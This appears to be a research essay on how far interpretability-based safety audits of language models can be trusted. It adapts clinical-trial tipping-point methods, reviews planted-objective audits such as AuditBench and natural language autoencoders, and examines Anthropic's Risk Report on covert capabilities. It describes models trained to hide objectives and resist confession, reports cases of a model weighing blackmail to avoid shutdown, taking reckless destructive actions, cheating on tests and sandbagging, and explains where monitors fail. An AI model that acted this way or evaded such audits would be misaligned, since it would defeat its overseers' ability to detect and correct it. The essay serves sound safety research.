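The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes two kinds of model for this analysis. A pattern-mixture model links the average in the missing group to the average in the observed group:

g(unexamined rate) = g(examined rate) + Δ

The function g sets the scale. For a measurement such as blood pressure, g can leave the number unchanged, so Δ is a plain difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, a convenient choice is the log-odds, g(u) = ln(u ÷ (1 − u)), which keeps the resulting rate between 0 and 1. When Δ is zero, the two groups have the same rate. At the audit's tipping point,

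Δ = ln(0.00575 ÷ 0.99425) − ln(0.002 ÷ 0.998) ≈ 1.06

A selection model instead describes how the chance of going missing depends on the outcome:

ln(P(R = 0 | Y) ÷ P(R = 1 | Y)) = h + αY

Here h sets the odds that a harmless feature goes unexamined, and α is the extra log-odds if the feature is harmful. At the tipping point, 460 harmful features are unexamined and 40 are examined, so their odds of going unexamined are 11.5 to 1. Among harmless features, 79,540 are unexamined and 19,960 are examined, so the odds are about 4 to 1. α is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, which is again 1.06. With a yes-or-no outcome and no recorded traits, α always equals Δ, because both measure the same association between harm and going unexamined.

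People can't estimate either number from the audit's results, so they have to judge which values are plausible. In *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel, 2019), Roderick Little prefers pattern-mixture models because their parameters are easier to explain to non-statisticians. But auditors might find the selection version easier, since they would be judging whether they could have examined only 8% of the harmful features while examining 20% of the harmless ones.

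### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Δ and α measure the gap between the two groups but not its cause. Other methods calculate how strong an unrecorded trait would have to be to produce the gap.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed one for studies that compare people with the same recorded traits. His parameter Γ (gamma) limits how much the odds of selection can differ between any two of them:

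1/Γ ≤ odds for the first ÷ odds for the second ≤ Γ

Γ is the largest factor by which an unrecorded trait could multiply a feature's odds of being selected for the audit. A value of 1 means unrecorded traits have no effect on selection, and a value of 2 means one could double the odds. The analyst raises Γ until the conclusion could fail.

If auditors record no traits, the invented audit's verdict fails at a Γ of about 2.9. If they allow for rarity, the best estimate rises from 200 harmful features to 300, and the verdict fails at a Γ of about 1.8. Rarity already accounts for part of the gap, so a hidden trait has to account for less. We therefore can't rank two audits that record different traits by Γ alone.

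The E-value considers two strengths separately: how closely the hidden trait goes with selection, and how closely it goes with the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates it with a 1958 study in which American smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose smoking did not cause cancer, and a hidden trait, such as a gene, made people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. If the trait is equally strong in both respects, the minimum strength is

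E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the observed risk ratio. For 10.73 this is about 21, so the gene would have to be 21 times as common among smokers and make cancer 21 times as likely. It could be weaker in one respect only if it were stronger in the other.

An auditor can use the same formula to calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be to create a gap that nobody has observed. For a ratio of 2.9, the E-value is 5.2, so the trait would have to be about five times as common among unexamined features as among examined ones and make a feature about five times as likely to be harmful. Those values are enough only if every unexamined feature has the trait. If 10% of them have it, and it is still about five times as common among them, it must make harm about 43 times as likely.

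A trait closely tied to harm could easily be as strong as these numbers require. Suppose training against a monitor pushed 300 harmful features into a form that the dictionary can't represent. They would be less than 0.4% of the unexamined features, but together with the 160 expected from the rate among examined features, they would use up the whole allowance of 460.

### Is 2.9 a large number?

Economists often judge a tipping point by comparing it with the influence of variables they have recorded. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) restates a version that Cinelli and Hazlett published in 2020 for regression, which estimates an effect while holding recorded variables fixed. Suppose joining a training programme explains 10% of the variation in wages that the recorded variables leave unexplained. Their robustness value is

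RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = 0.1 ÷ 0.9

which is about 28%. A hidden variable could reduce the estimated effect to zero if it explained 28% of the remaining variation both in wages and in who joined. If it explained *all* the remaining variation in wages, it would need to explain only 10% of the variation in who joined.

Whether 28% is a lot depends on what else affects wages, so researchers compare it with what a known variable, such as education, explains. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) gives a procedure for weighted estimates. The analyst leaves out one recorded variable at a time, recalculates the weights, and treats the change as the effect of a hidden variable of similar strength.

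In the invented audit, leaving out rarity lowers the estimate from 300 harmful features to 200. A hidden trait that added another 100 would bring the total to 400, which is below the limit of 500, so the model would still pass. The trait would have to add 200, twice as much as rarity does, to reach the limit.

Two other comparisons are less reassuring, because their ratios exceed 2.9. Among the examined features, rare ones were harmful 3.5 times as often as common ones, and those that took hours to interpret were harmful six times as often as the examined features overall. But the first ratio can't be compared directly with 2.9, because 40% of the examined features were rare too, so rarity accounts for a ratio of only 1.6 between the unexamined and examined rates. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) warns more generally that there are many ways to define the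 relative importance of observed and hidden variables, each giving a different robustness check.

Auditors know how much effort each examined feature took to interpret, but not how much each unexamined feature would take. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) covers this kind of problem, in which researchers have measured a trait in the sample but not in the population. The only unknown is then how common the trait is in the population. In the audit, 1.2% of the difficult features were harmful, compared with 0.15% of the others. If the rates are the same among the unexamined features, the verdict changes once about 41% of them are difficult. Auditors can check that share more easily than a claim about harm, by trying to interpret a few hundred randomly chosen unexamined features and recording how long each takes.

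#### The unexamined part may be unlike anything observed

All these comparisons assume that hidden differences are not much larger than observed ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the literature gives no inherent reason to expect this, and Peng Ding writes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that he knows of no formal justification for it. The assumption is especially doubtful for a model trained against a monitor, since the auditors' tools may measure only the traits that training did not change.

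In other fields, the unexamined group can differ from the examined one by more than a factor of 2.9. Little and colleagues describe a survey in Zambia that visited 7,164 households to estimate how many men had HIV, and obtained 5,145 specimens. The rate among those tested was 12.2%. The survey assigned interviewers at random, and some persuaded more people to be tested than others did. If the more persuasive interviewers also find a higher rate of infection, reluctant people are probably infected more often. A method based on this idea estimated the overall rate at 21.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.2% to 25.9%. That estimate implies that about 44% of the untested men were infected, 3.6 times the rate among those tested. Auditors could copy the design by assigning features at random to more and less persistent interpreters.

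Supporters of benchmarking can reply that it gives critics and developers a definite number to argue about, and sometimes to test, even though it doesn't set a limit on hidden differences. At the tipping point, a random follow-up sample of 3,000 unexamined features would contain about 17 harmful ones, compared with 6 if the rate were the same as among the examined features. This is a good reply for features that auditors can sample, but it doesn't help with features that have no latent.

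It therefore makes sense to give those features their own tipping point. In the version of the example where 15,000 rare features have no latent, the weighted estimate for the other 85,000 was 248 harmful features. The verdict changes if more than 252 of the 15,000 are harmful, or about 1.7%. That is nearly five times the rate among examined rare features, but a rate that high might be plausible for features that training has hidden. Auditors can also vary the rates in both groups together to find combinations of assumptions that would change the verdict. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way analyses of this kind in the evoke and evoke+ trials.

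### When the claim is that no such feature exists

A single harmful feature is enough to make a claim of absence false, so auditors learn little by varying the number of harmful features they assume. If they search for features that make a model sabotage safety research and find none, the rate among the examined features is zero. As with the cap of ten, multiplying that rate doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. The log-odds of a zero rate are also undefined.

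An analyst can instead assume that one such feature exists and vary how much damage it does. If the feature is active in a share p of conversations and raises the chance of sabotage by s when active, it adds p × s acts of sabotage per conversation on average. Suppose the developer will accept at most one added act per million conversations.

| How often the missed feature is active | Increase in the chance of sabotage at the tipping point |
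|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 percentage points |
| 1 in a million | 100 percentage points |

A feature active in fewer than one conversation in a million can't exceed this limit by itself. But if one act of sabotage could do 1,000 times the damage the developer assumed, the limit should be 1,000 times lower. A feature active in one conversation in 10 million would then reach the limit if it raised the chance of sabotage in those conversations by 1 percentage point.

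Auditors can compare these values of s with what happens when they strengthen or remove features they have examined. They can also use random-subset patching to put an upper limit on the average effect of a missed component on a set of prompts. Neither method rules out a strong effect that depends on an untested trigger. Auditors can then claim that no missed feature is likely to do more than a stated amount of damage, which is weaker than claiming that no harmful feature was missed but easier to support.

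### Tipping points in drug trials

In medicine, tipping-point analysis usually tests the conclusion that a drug has a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. It has supported some published conclusions and undermined others.

The ETHOS trial tested inhalers for chronic lung disease in 8,509 patients over a year. Patients who took a combination of three drugs died less often than those who took a particular pair of them, but the researchers did not know whether 384 patients were alive at the end. Martinez, Rabe and colleagues, several of whom worked for the inhaler's maker, AstraZeneca, tested how much this mattered in *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* (2021). Their test supported the finding. In the original data, the difference would have lost significance if the death rate in the three-drug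 group became six to seven times as high after patients left the trial.

The researchers then traced 354 of the 384 missing patients through relatives, obituaries, voter registration records and social media, which strengthened the conclusion much more than any argument about the missing patients could have. The estimated reduction in the risk of death hardly changed, from 46% to 49%, but the tipping point rose to more than 220 times. The result would have remained significant even if 8 of the 10 people still missing from the three-drug group had died and all 5 missing from the two-drug group had lived.

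IMPROVE-IT had the opposite outcome. This trial followed about 18,000 heart patients for up to seven years and found that adding ezetimibe to another cholesterol drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 6%. Dinerstein explains in *Tipping Point Analysis* that the researchers had assumed 6.6% of the missing patients had such an event. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) roughly doubled that to 13.5%, the rate observed in the trial's first year, the difference was no longer significant. The FDA refused to approve the new use. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes down expanded ezetimibe indications*, advisers voted 10–5 against approval and also thought the benefit was very small, which makes a result easier to overturn by changing the assumptions.

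A tipping point also depends on what counts as missing. Little and colleagues discuss a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in about 15,000 patients. When the analysis counted every event up to the end of the study, the result would lose significance if the risk for patients who dropped out of the treatment groups was 160% higher than expected. When it counted only events within a month of dropping out, the risk had to be 2,300% higher. The second analysis had much less missing data, but it answered a narrower question, and Little says the statisticians found it "a bit fishy". Auditors could raise their tipping point by limiting the verdict to features with a latent, but that too would leave part of the original question unanswered.

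*Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* tested 91 trials under several assumptions. If patients lost from the treatment group had events three times as often as those who stayed, while the rate in the control group did not change, 16% of the trials lost significance. Under the worst-case assumption, 33% did. A factor of three is within the range that medical reviewers think worth testing, so an audit whose verdict changes at a factor of 2.9 should not call that verdict robust without further evidence.

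### Planning the analysis before the audit

The National Research Council recommended that trial sponsors specify their methods for missing data in the protocol, before the trial begins, and explain the assumptions in terms that clinicians can understand. It also recommended making sensitivity analysis a mandatory part of the main results. Auditors following this advice would set the limit of 500, the comparisons and the range of plausible rates before opening any latents. Otherwise, they could learn that their verdict changes at 2.9 and then decide that nothing above 2.5 is plausible.

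Auditors should also decide in advance how the sensitivity analysis will affect the verdict, because the Council found no scientific consensus on this. It described three options: report the lowest and highest results over the plausible range of assumptions, treat a conclusion as uncertain if a plausible assumption overturns it, or average the results over the possible assumptions.

Suppose the auditors think there is a 50% chance that unexamined features are harmful as often as examined ones, a 30% chance that they are harmful twice as often, and a 20% chance that they are harmful five times as often. The estimated total number of harmful features then ranges from 200 to 840, with an average of 376. If the developer considers only the average, the model passes. If the developer also considers the range, the verdict is uncertain, because there is a 20% chance that the model has 840 harmful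 features.

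## What do audits of models with planted problems miss?

A tipping point shows how many harmful features an audit would have to miss before its verdict was wrong, but not how many such features audits usually miss. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer, so researchers can deliberately train a problem into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the problem is. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

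Researchers can use planted problems to estimate how many natural problems an audit missed, but the estimate depends on how easy the natural problems are to find. Suppose researchers plant 20 problems in a model, and the auditors find 9 of them (45%) along with 6 problems that nobody planted. If natural problems are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 6 ÷ 0.45, or 13, natural problems, and the audit missed about 7. If natural problems are only a third as easy to find, the auditors found 15% of them, so the model had about 40 and the audit missed about 34.

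In practice, researchers usually plant one problem per model and report how often auditors find it. For auditors who work from a model's internals,

success rate = chance of examining a relevant feature × detection rate

If auditors examine a relevant feature in half of all audits and recognize it in 40% of those, their success rate is 20%. Only the 40% belongs in the correction for a follow-up sample, so published success rates can't be used there directly. A low success rate may mean that the tools didn't lead auditors to a relevant feature or that the auditors didn't recognize it, and these failures need different remedies.

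### An objective hidden in a model

Several tests reuse a problem from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). It involves reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how researchers planted it in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

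- they trained the model on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share;
- they then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The biases range from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to ones that could hurt people, such as a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. The auditors have to find the goal behind all the odd behaviour, which is to do whatever reward models are said to score highly.

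Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that played the original game found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to over 99%. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work also depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the invented documents. A problem that arises naturally may have no such documents in its training data.

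The SAE's contribution depended on the same documents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can take the auditors' role, which lets researchers repeat such games. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the documents about the Oxford study. They worry that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

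An SAE trained on generic text had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. An auditor could examine the chocolate latent, correctly judge it harmless, and still miss the planted objective.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a tool without a fixed dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the audited model:

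- the verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a short explanation of it;
- the reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation;
- training rewards the verbalizer for a small |h − ĥ|² and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. This lets the NLA explain about 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises that to 60% to 80%. The rest remains unexplained, but the NLA can describe something for which a dictionary has no entry.

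Anthropic reports that in the hidden-objective game, an AI auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement, especially because the researchers had trained the NLA on generic text. But they built it from copies of the compromised model, which had learned from the invented documents.

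If each audit succeeds 15% of the time, five independent audits would have a 56% chance of including at least one success. But audits that use the same tool at the same layer are not independent, and the auditors would still have to work out which of the five reports was right.

The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so even 12% may be too high an estimate for them.

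NLAs also need too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each answer. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared less often in the NLA explanations than in the model's own written reasoning. If an answer has 3,000 tokens and only 20 of them reveal the suspicion, a sample of 50 has about a 28% chance of including any of them. In this test, the researchers could see what the sample had missed because the model had written down its suspicion.

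Auditors can be more selective about which tokens they explain. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied explanations of concealment and of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions worked nearly as well as explaining all of them. But an auditor facing an unknown threat can't tell in advance whether it will resemble those three datasets or the fourth.

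Another way to save money is to average the activations of several tokens and explain the average. If a feature is active on only one of 64 tokens, averaging divides its strength by 64 but divides unrelated, randomly varying content by only about 8, so the feature becomes about eight times harder to distinguish from that content. A feature active on all 64 tokens keeps its full strength and becomes about eight times easier to distinguish. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found both effects in Qwen3-8B. Averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover a secret word. It also made it easier to notice when the model had invented a fact, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

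They also found that longer training can make an NLA worse for auditing. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations revealed less about when a text was written and how the model had solved a math problem. Training rewards explanations that help rebuild the activation, and a fact that matters to an auditor may not help much with that.

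### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

AuditBench tests auditors on many planted problems instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess. The milder form of this second training showed the model better answers, and the stronger form also penalized confessions. Combining the two planting methods with the two forms of training gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

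An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. It did so in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and it did not read any activations.

The next table shows the average effect of five tools that read or change activations, compared with chat alone.

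| Planted with | Training against confession | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The effect is close to zero when averaged over the four groups. One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, pulls the average down because it cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The SAE tool had little effect on any of the four groups.

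Some of these failures happened after a tool had pointed to the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool was useful for a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, where latents about AI governance and criticism of government raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

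Other failures probably came from the choice of prompts. One model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped with this model. Most of them used 50 general-purpose prompts, which may never have activated the relevant features.

A single average hides how much success varied with the behaviour and the training method. Using chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. The researchers planted behaviours using either documents or conversations, and trained the models against confessing with either a milder or a stronger method. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, and in 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger one.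 This is some evidence that training against detection makes problems harder to find, although the models were not trained against tools that read activations.

Allowing ten guesses also makes the agent look more reliable than it would be in a real audit. Up to nine of the guesses can be wrong in a successful run, and an auditor looking for a problem that nobody planted has no known answer to show which guess is right.

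Auditors may still need access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. They also think better use of the tools would probably improve their own results.

### A second dictionary for what the first leaves out

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the audited model with other models to decide which features deserve attention. Their method works as follows:

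- run the same text through a panel of four models, and train one shared dictionary to reconstruct the activations of all four;
- run new text through the panel and the audited model, and fit a linear map D that predicts the audited model's activation h from the strengths z of the shared latents;
- subtract the prediction to get the remainder, r = h − Dz;
- train a second dictionary, an ordinary SAE, on r alone.

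The strengths z come only from the panel, so the remainder contains whatever the audited model represents that can't be predicted from the other models' activations on the same text.

For example, suppose the shared dictionary has one latent for desserts and one for questions. On a question about dessert, their strengths are z = (2, 1). The map sends the dessert latent to (1, 0, 0) and the question latent to (0, 1, 0), so it predicts (2, 1, 0). If the audited model's activation is (2, 1, 3), the remainder is (0, 0, 3). The 3 could come from a feature that no panel model has, such as one for advertising a particular brand. An ordinary SAE would also need latents for desserts and questions, but the second dictionary can use all its latents for the remainder.

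Wu and Che planted the same three objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: to promote an invented dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy, and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on similar transcripts that didn't. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six cases. They tested two alternatives on Mistral only, including a crosscoder, here a single dictionary shared by the audited model and one other.

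| Method | Average rank of the objective | Median activity ratio of the top six latents | Training text for each audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder | 9 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Second dictionary | 1 | 8.5 | About 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts |

The alternatives separated the two kinds of transcript slightly better by activity ratio, which compares a latent's average strength on each kind. An auditor who read the top 20 of the 4,096 latents in each dictionary in the table would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods. The clearer advantage is in the amount of training needed, though the figures leave out the 150 million tokens used to train the shared dictionary, which can serve many audits.

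Wu and Che also checked that the latents affected behaviour. When they pushed the activations strongly away from the directions of the top six latents, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of answers to none. It remained absent from the control answers.

This method lets auditors study part of the reconstruction error. They can label the second dictionary's latents, switch them off, or draw a random sample of them. A follow-up sample could then include some features that had no latent before. Engels and colleagues had also trained SAEs on reconstruction error, but without other models for comparison they couldn't tell whether a leftover feature was unusual.

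The second dictionary left about 6% of the variance in the remainder unexplained, and Wu and Che examined only one layer of each model. The second dictionary also can't reveal a fault that every panel model shares. If all four models flatter their users, the shared dictionary will include flattery as normal behavior.

What counts as unusual therefore depends on the panel. The shared dictionary left 53% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was on the panel, and 73% when it wasn't. In that 73%, Wu and Che found latents about emergency powers and restrictions on the media. They present this as a fact about Qwen relative to four particular models, all trained in the West.

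The linear map can also hide a problem. In the dessert example, suppose the text used to fit the map includes many dessert passages, all of which activate the advertising feature. The map could then send the dessert latent to (1, 0, 1.5), which predicts the whole activation (2, 1, 3) and leaves no remainder. Wu and Che reduced this risk by fitting the map on neutral text, but auditors who don't know what the problem is can't be sure which text is neutral.

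The perfect ranking also depended on transcripts that already showed the objective. When Wu and Che trained second dictionaries on general web text, 2,939 latents were active for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. An auditor with no suspicions who read 100 of them at random would have a 3.4% chance of reading any particular latent for Mistral and a 1.5% chance for Qwen. If the problem never appeared in that text, there might not be a latent for it.

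### Are natural problems harder to find?

Researchers often plant a problem in a model through a short final stage of training on very similar texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this training can make the problem easy to detect even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after the final training and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens.

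Averaging over many texts makes a change that is always present easier to detect, because changes that depend on the text mostly cancel out. Suppose the training adds 0.5 along one direction on every text, while the text itself causes random changes with a standard deviation of 1. The 0.5 is hard to notice on one text, but averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part to about 0.01, 50 times smaller than the constant part.

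An AI agent that could see what these average changes represented identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent limited to chat. The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the final model with a version from before its chat training, even though that comparison also included the much larger change from chat training. Ordinary chat training by itself left few or no traces.

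The traces also shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the final training. When half the text was unrelated, the agents' average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. Mixing also weakened the planted belief in some models, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an audit tool that looks excellent on narrowly trained models could be much less useful on a model whose problem came from varied training.

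An auditor who knows how a problem was planted can also choose a tool that suits it. The best AuditBench tool, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents but helped much less on models trained with conversations. Nobody can match a tool to a natural problem's origin before finding the problem.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments, then asked an AI agent to predict, from the original transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour.

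SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) did not improve these predictions. This held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA explanations described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

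Karvonen and colleagues think that planted problems are easier to find because they add something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret, an auditor can find "moon" by looking for active concepts that don't appear in the prompt. In the randomNum example, everything relevant was already in the prompt, so there was nothing odd to notice.

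However, their result doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed on natural safety problems. The agent already knew which behaviour to explain, while a safety auditor often has to discover the behaviour first. The researchers also barred tools that change activations, since using these could come close to running the experiment the agent was meant to predict. But they are right that failing to identify causes anyone can check is a bad sign for identifying causes nobody can check.

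### Why plant problems anyway?

Despite these differences, Minder, Karvonen and their colleagues all support testing tools on cases where researchers know the answer. Otherwise, when an audit finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the model is safe or the tool is poor. Planted problems also let researchers compare tools fairly, because they can give the same model to many auditors and change one tool at a time.

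Failures on planted problems are more informative than successes. If a tool can't find a narrow, recent problem that leaves strong traces, it probably won't find a subtler one of the same kind. But a tool may find natural problems more often than planted ones, because some natural faults are obvious in ordinary conversation, while researchers train many models with planted problems to hide them.

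Better planting methods could narrow the gap, but researchers haven't settled on one. Karvonen and colleagues cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) on how much results can vary with the training method. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data, and recommends merging the trained model's weights partway back towards the original's. It found that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how well auditors do on that model, but didn't establish that one causes the other. It also warns that researchers could improve those measures without making the models more realistic.

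Until there is a better method, auditors should test their tools on several kinds of planted problem and report each success rate separately, because the differences can change an audit's conclusion. In the invented audit, if unexamined features are harmful as often as examined ones, the detection rate must be at least 40% for the model to stay within the developer's limit of 500 harmful features. AuditBench's success rates are at best a rough substitute for a detection rate, but they average 51% on its easiest group of models, which is above that threshold, and 22% on its hardest, which is below it.

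## What do published safety audits claim about the part they did not see?

Developers publish safety audits as long documents that combine tests of behaviour, reviews of training and some readings of the model's internals. They give the verdict in words such as "low risk", and rarely as a count such as 500 harmful features. Anthropic seems to describe its internal evidence in the most detail, so its documents are the best place to see how a developer reasons from the part it examined to a verdict on the whole model.

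### How internal evidence enters the verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic used them mainly to explain odd incidents, such as the tool result that the model misreported, and to compare training checkpoints. Most of the evidence on alignment came from behaviour, including automated audits of thousands of transcripts, trial use by staff and tests by outside groups. To decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mostly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could.

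In the card's introduction, Anthropic writes that "None of the issues we identified rise to concerning levels", which is a claim about what it examined. The same sentence goes on to describe the whole model, saying that "the model's overall safety profile is very good". To extrapolate from the first claim to the second, a reader has to assume that any issues Anthropic didn't identify are no worse than those it did.

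Internal evidence needs no such assumption when it reveals a problem. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Its interpretability work indicated that the model knew these actions were transgressive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Both findings would stand even if the tools had examined only a tiny part of the model. But finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none unless we know how likely the tools were to detect it.

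### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a much more explicit argument about what the company hasn't seen. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its definition of misalignment, which applies to a single computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it and it could plausibly influence the output. Anthropic adds that "Misaligned computation need not be observable." In survey notation, Y has a value even where it was not observed (R = 0).

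Anthropic calls misalignment known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and unknown otherwise. Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss it. Anthropic calls it severe if it could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe, such as a model escaping with its own weights.

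Claim 3 of the argument is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four subclaims.

| Subclaim | How unlikely the misalignment is | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1: experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Track record, mostly of behaviour |
| 3.2: experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely | Training experiments |
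| 3.3: the training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Training history |
| 3.4: the alignment assessment | Unlikely | Behaviour, with some evidence from internals |

So evidence from internals directly supports only one of the four, alongside behavioural tests. This is sensible given how much the tools miss, but it means that the verdict on Claim 3 rests mostly on evidence other than interpretability. The evidence for 3.2 also has a weakness seen in other tests that use planted problems. Anthropic found that models it had trained to be misaligned misbehaved conspicuously, but misalignment that arises by accident may be subtler.

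#### The claim that the others depend on

Four moderately strong subclaims can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. However, several of them depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

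Invented numbers can show how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose pervasive misalignment would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed in earlier models and a 20% chance of getting through the new model's alignment assessment. If these failures are independent, the misalignment has a 4% chance of escaping both checks. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, in which case both checks fail. The chance of escaping both rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or about 14%.

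Anthropic supports Claim 1 with evidence that the models do badly at tasks such as hiding what they are doing or reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize these tests too. He finds the NLA evidence somewhat reassuring on this point. Internal evidence may matter more for Claim 1 than for Claim 3, because reasoning that a model hides from its written answers may still be visible in its activations.

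The claim may already be weaker for newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released after the Risk Report, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

#### Narrow triggers and unlisted dangers

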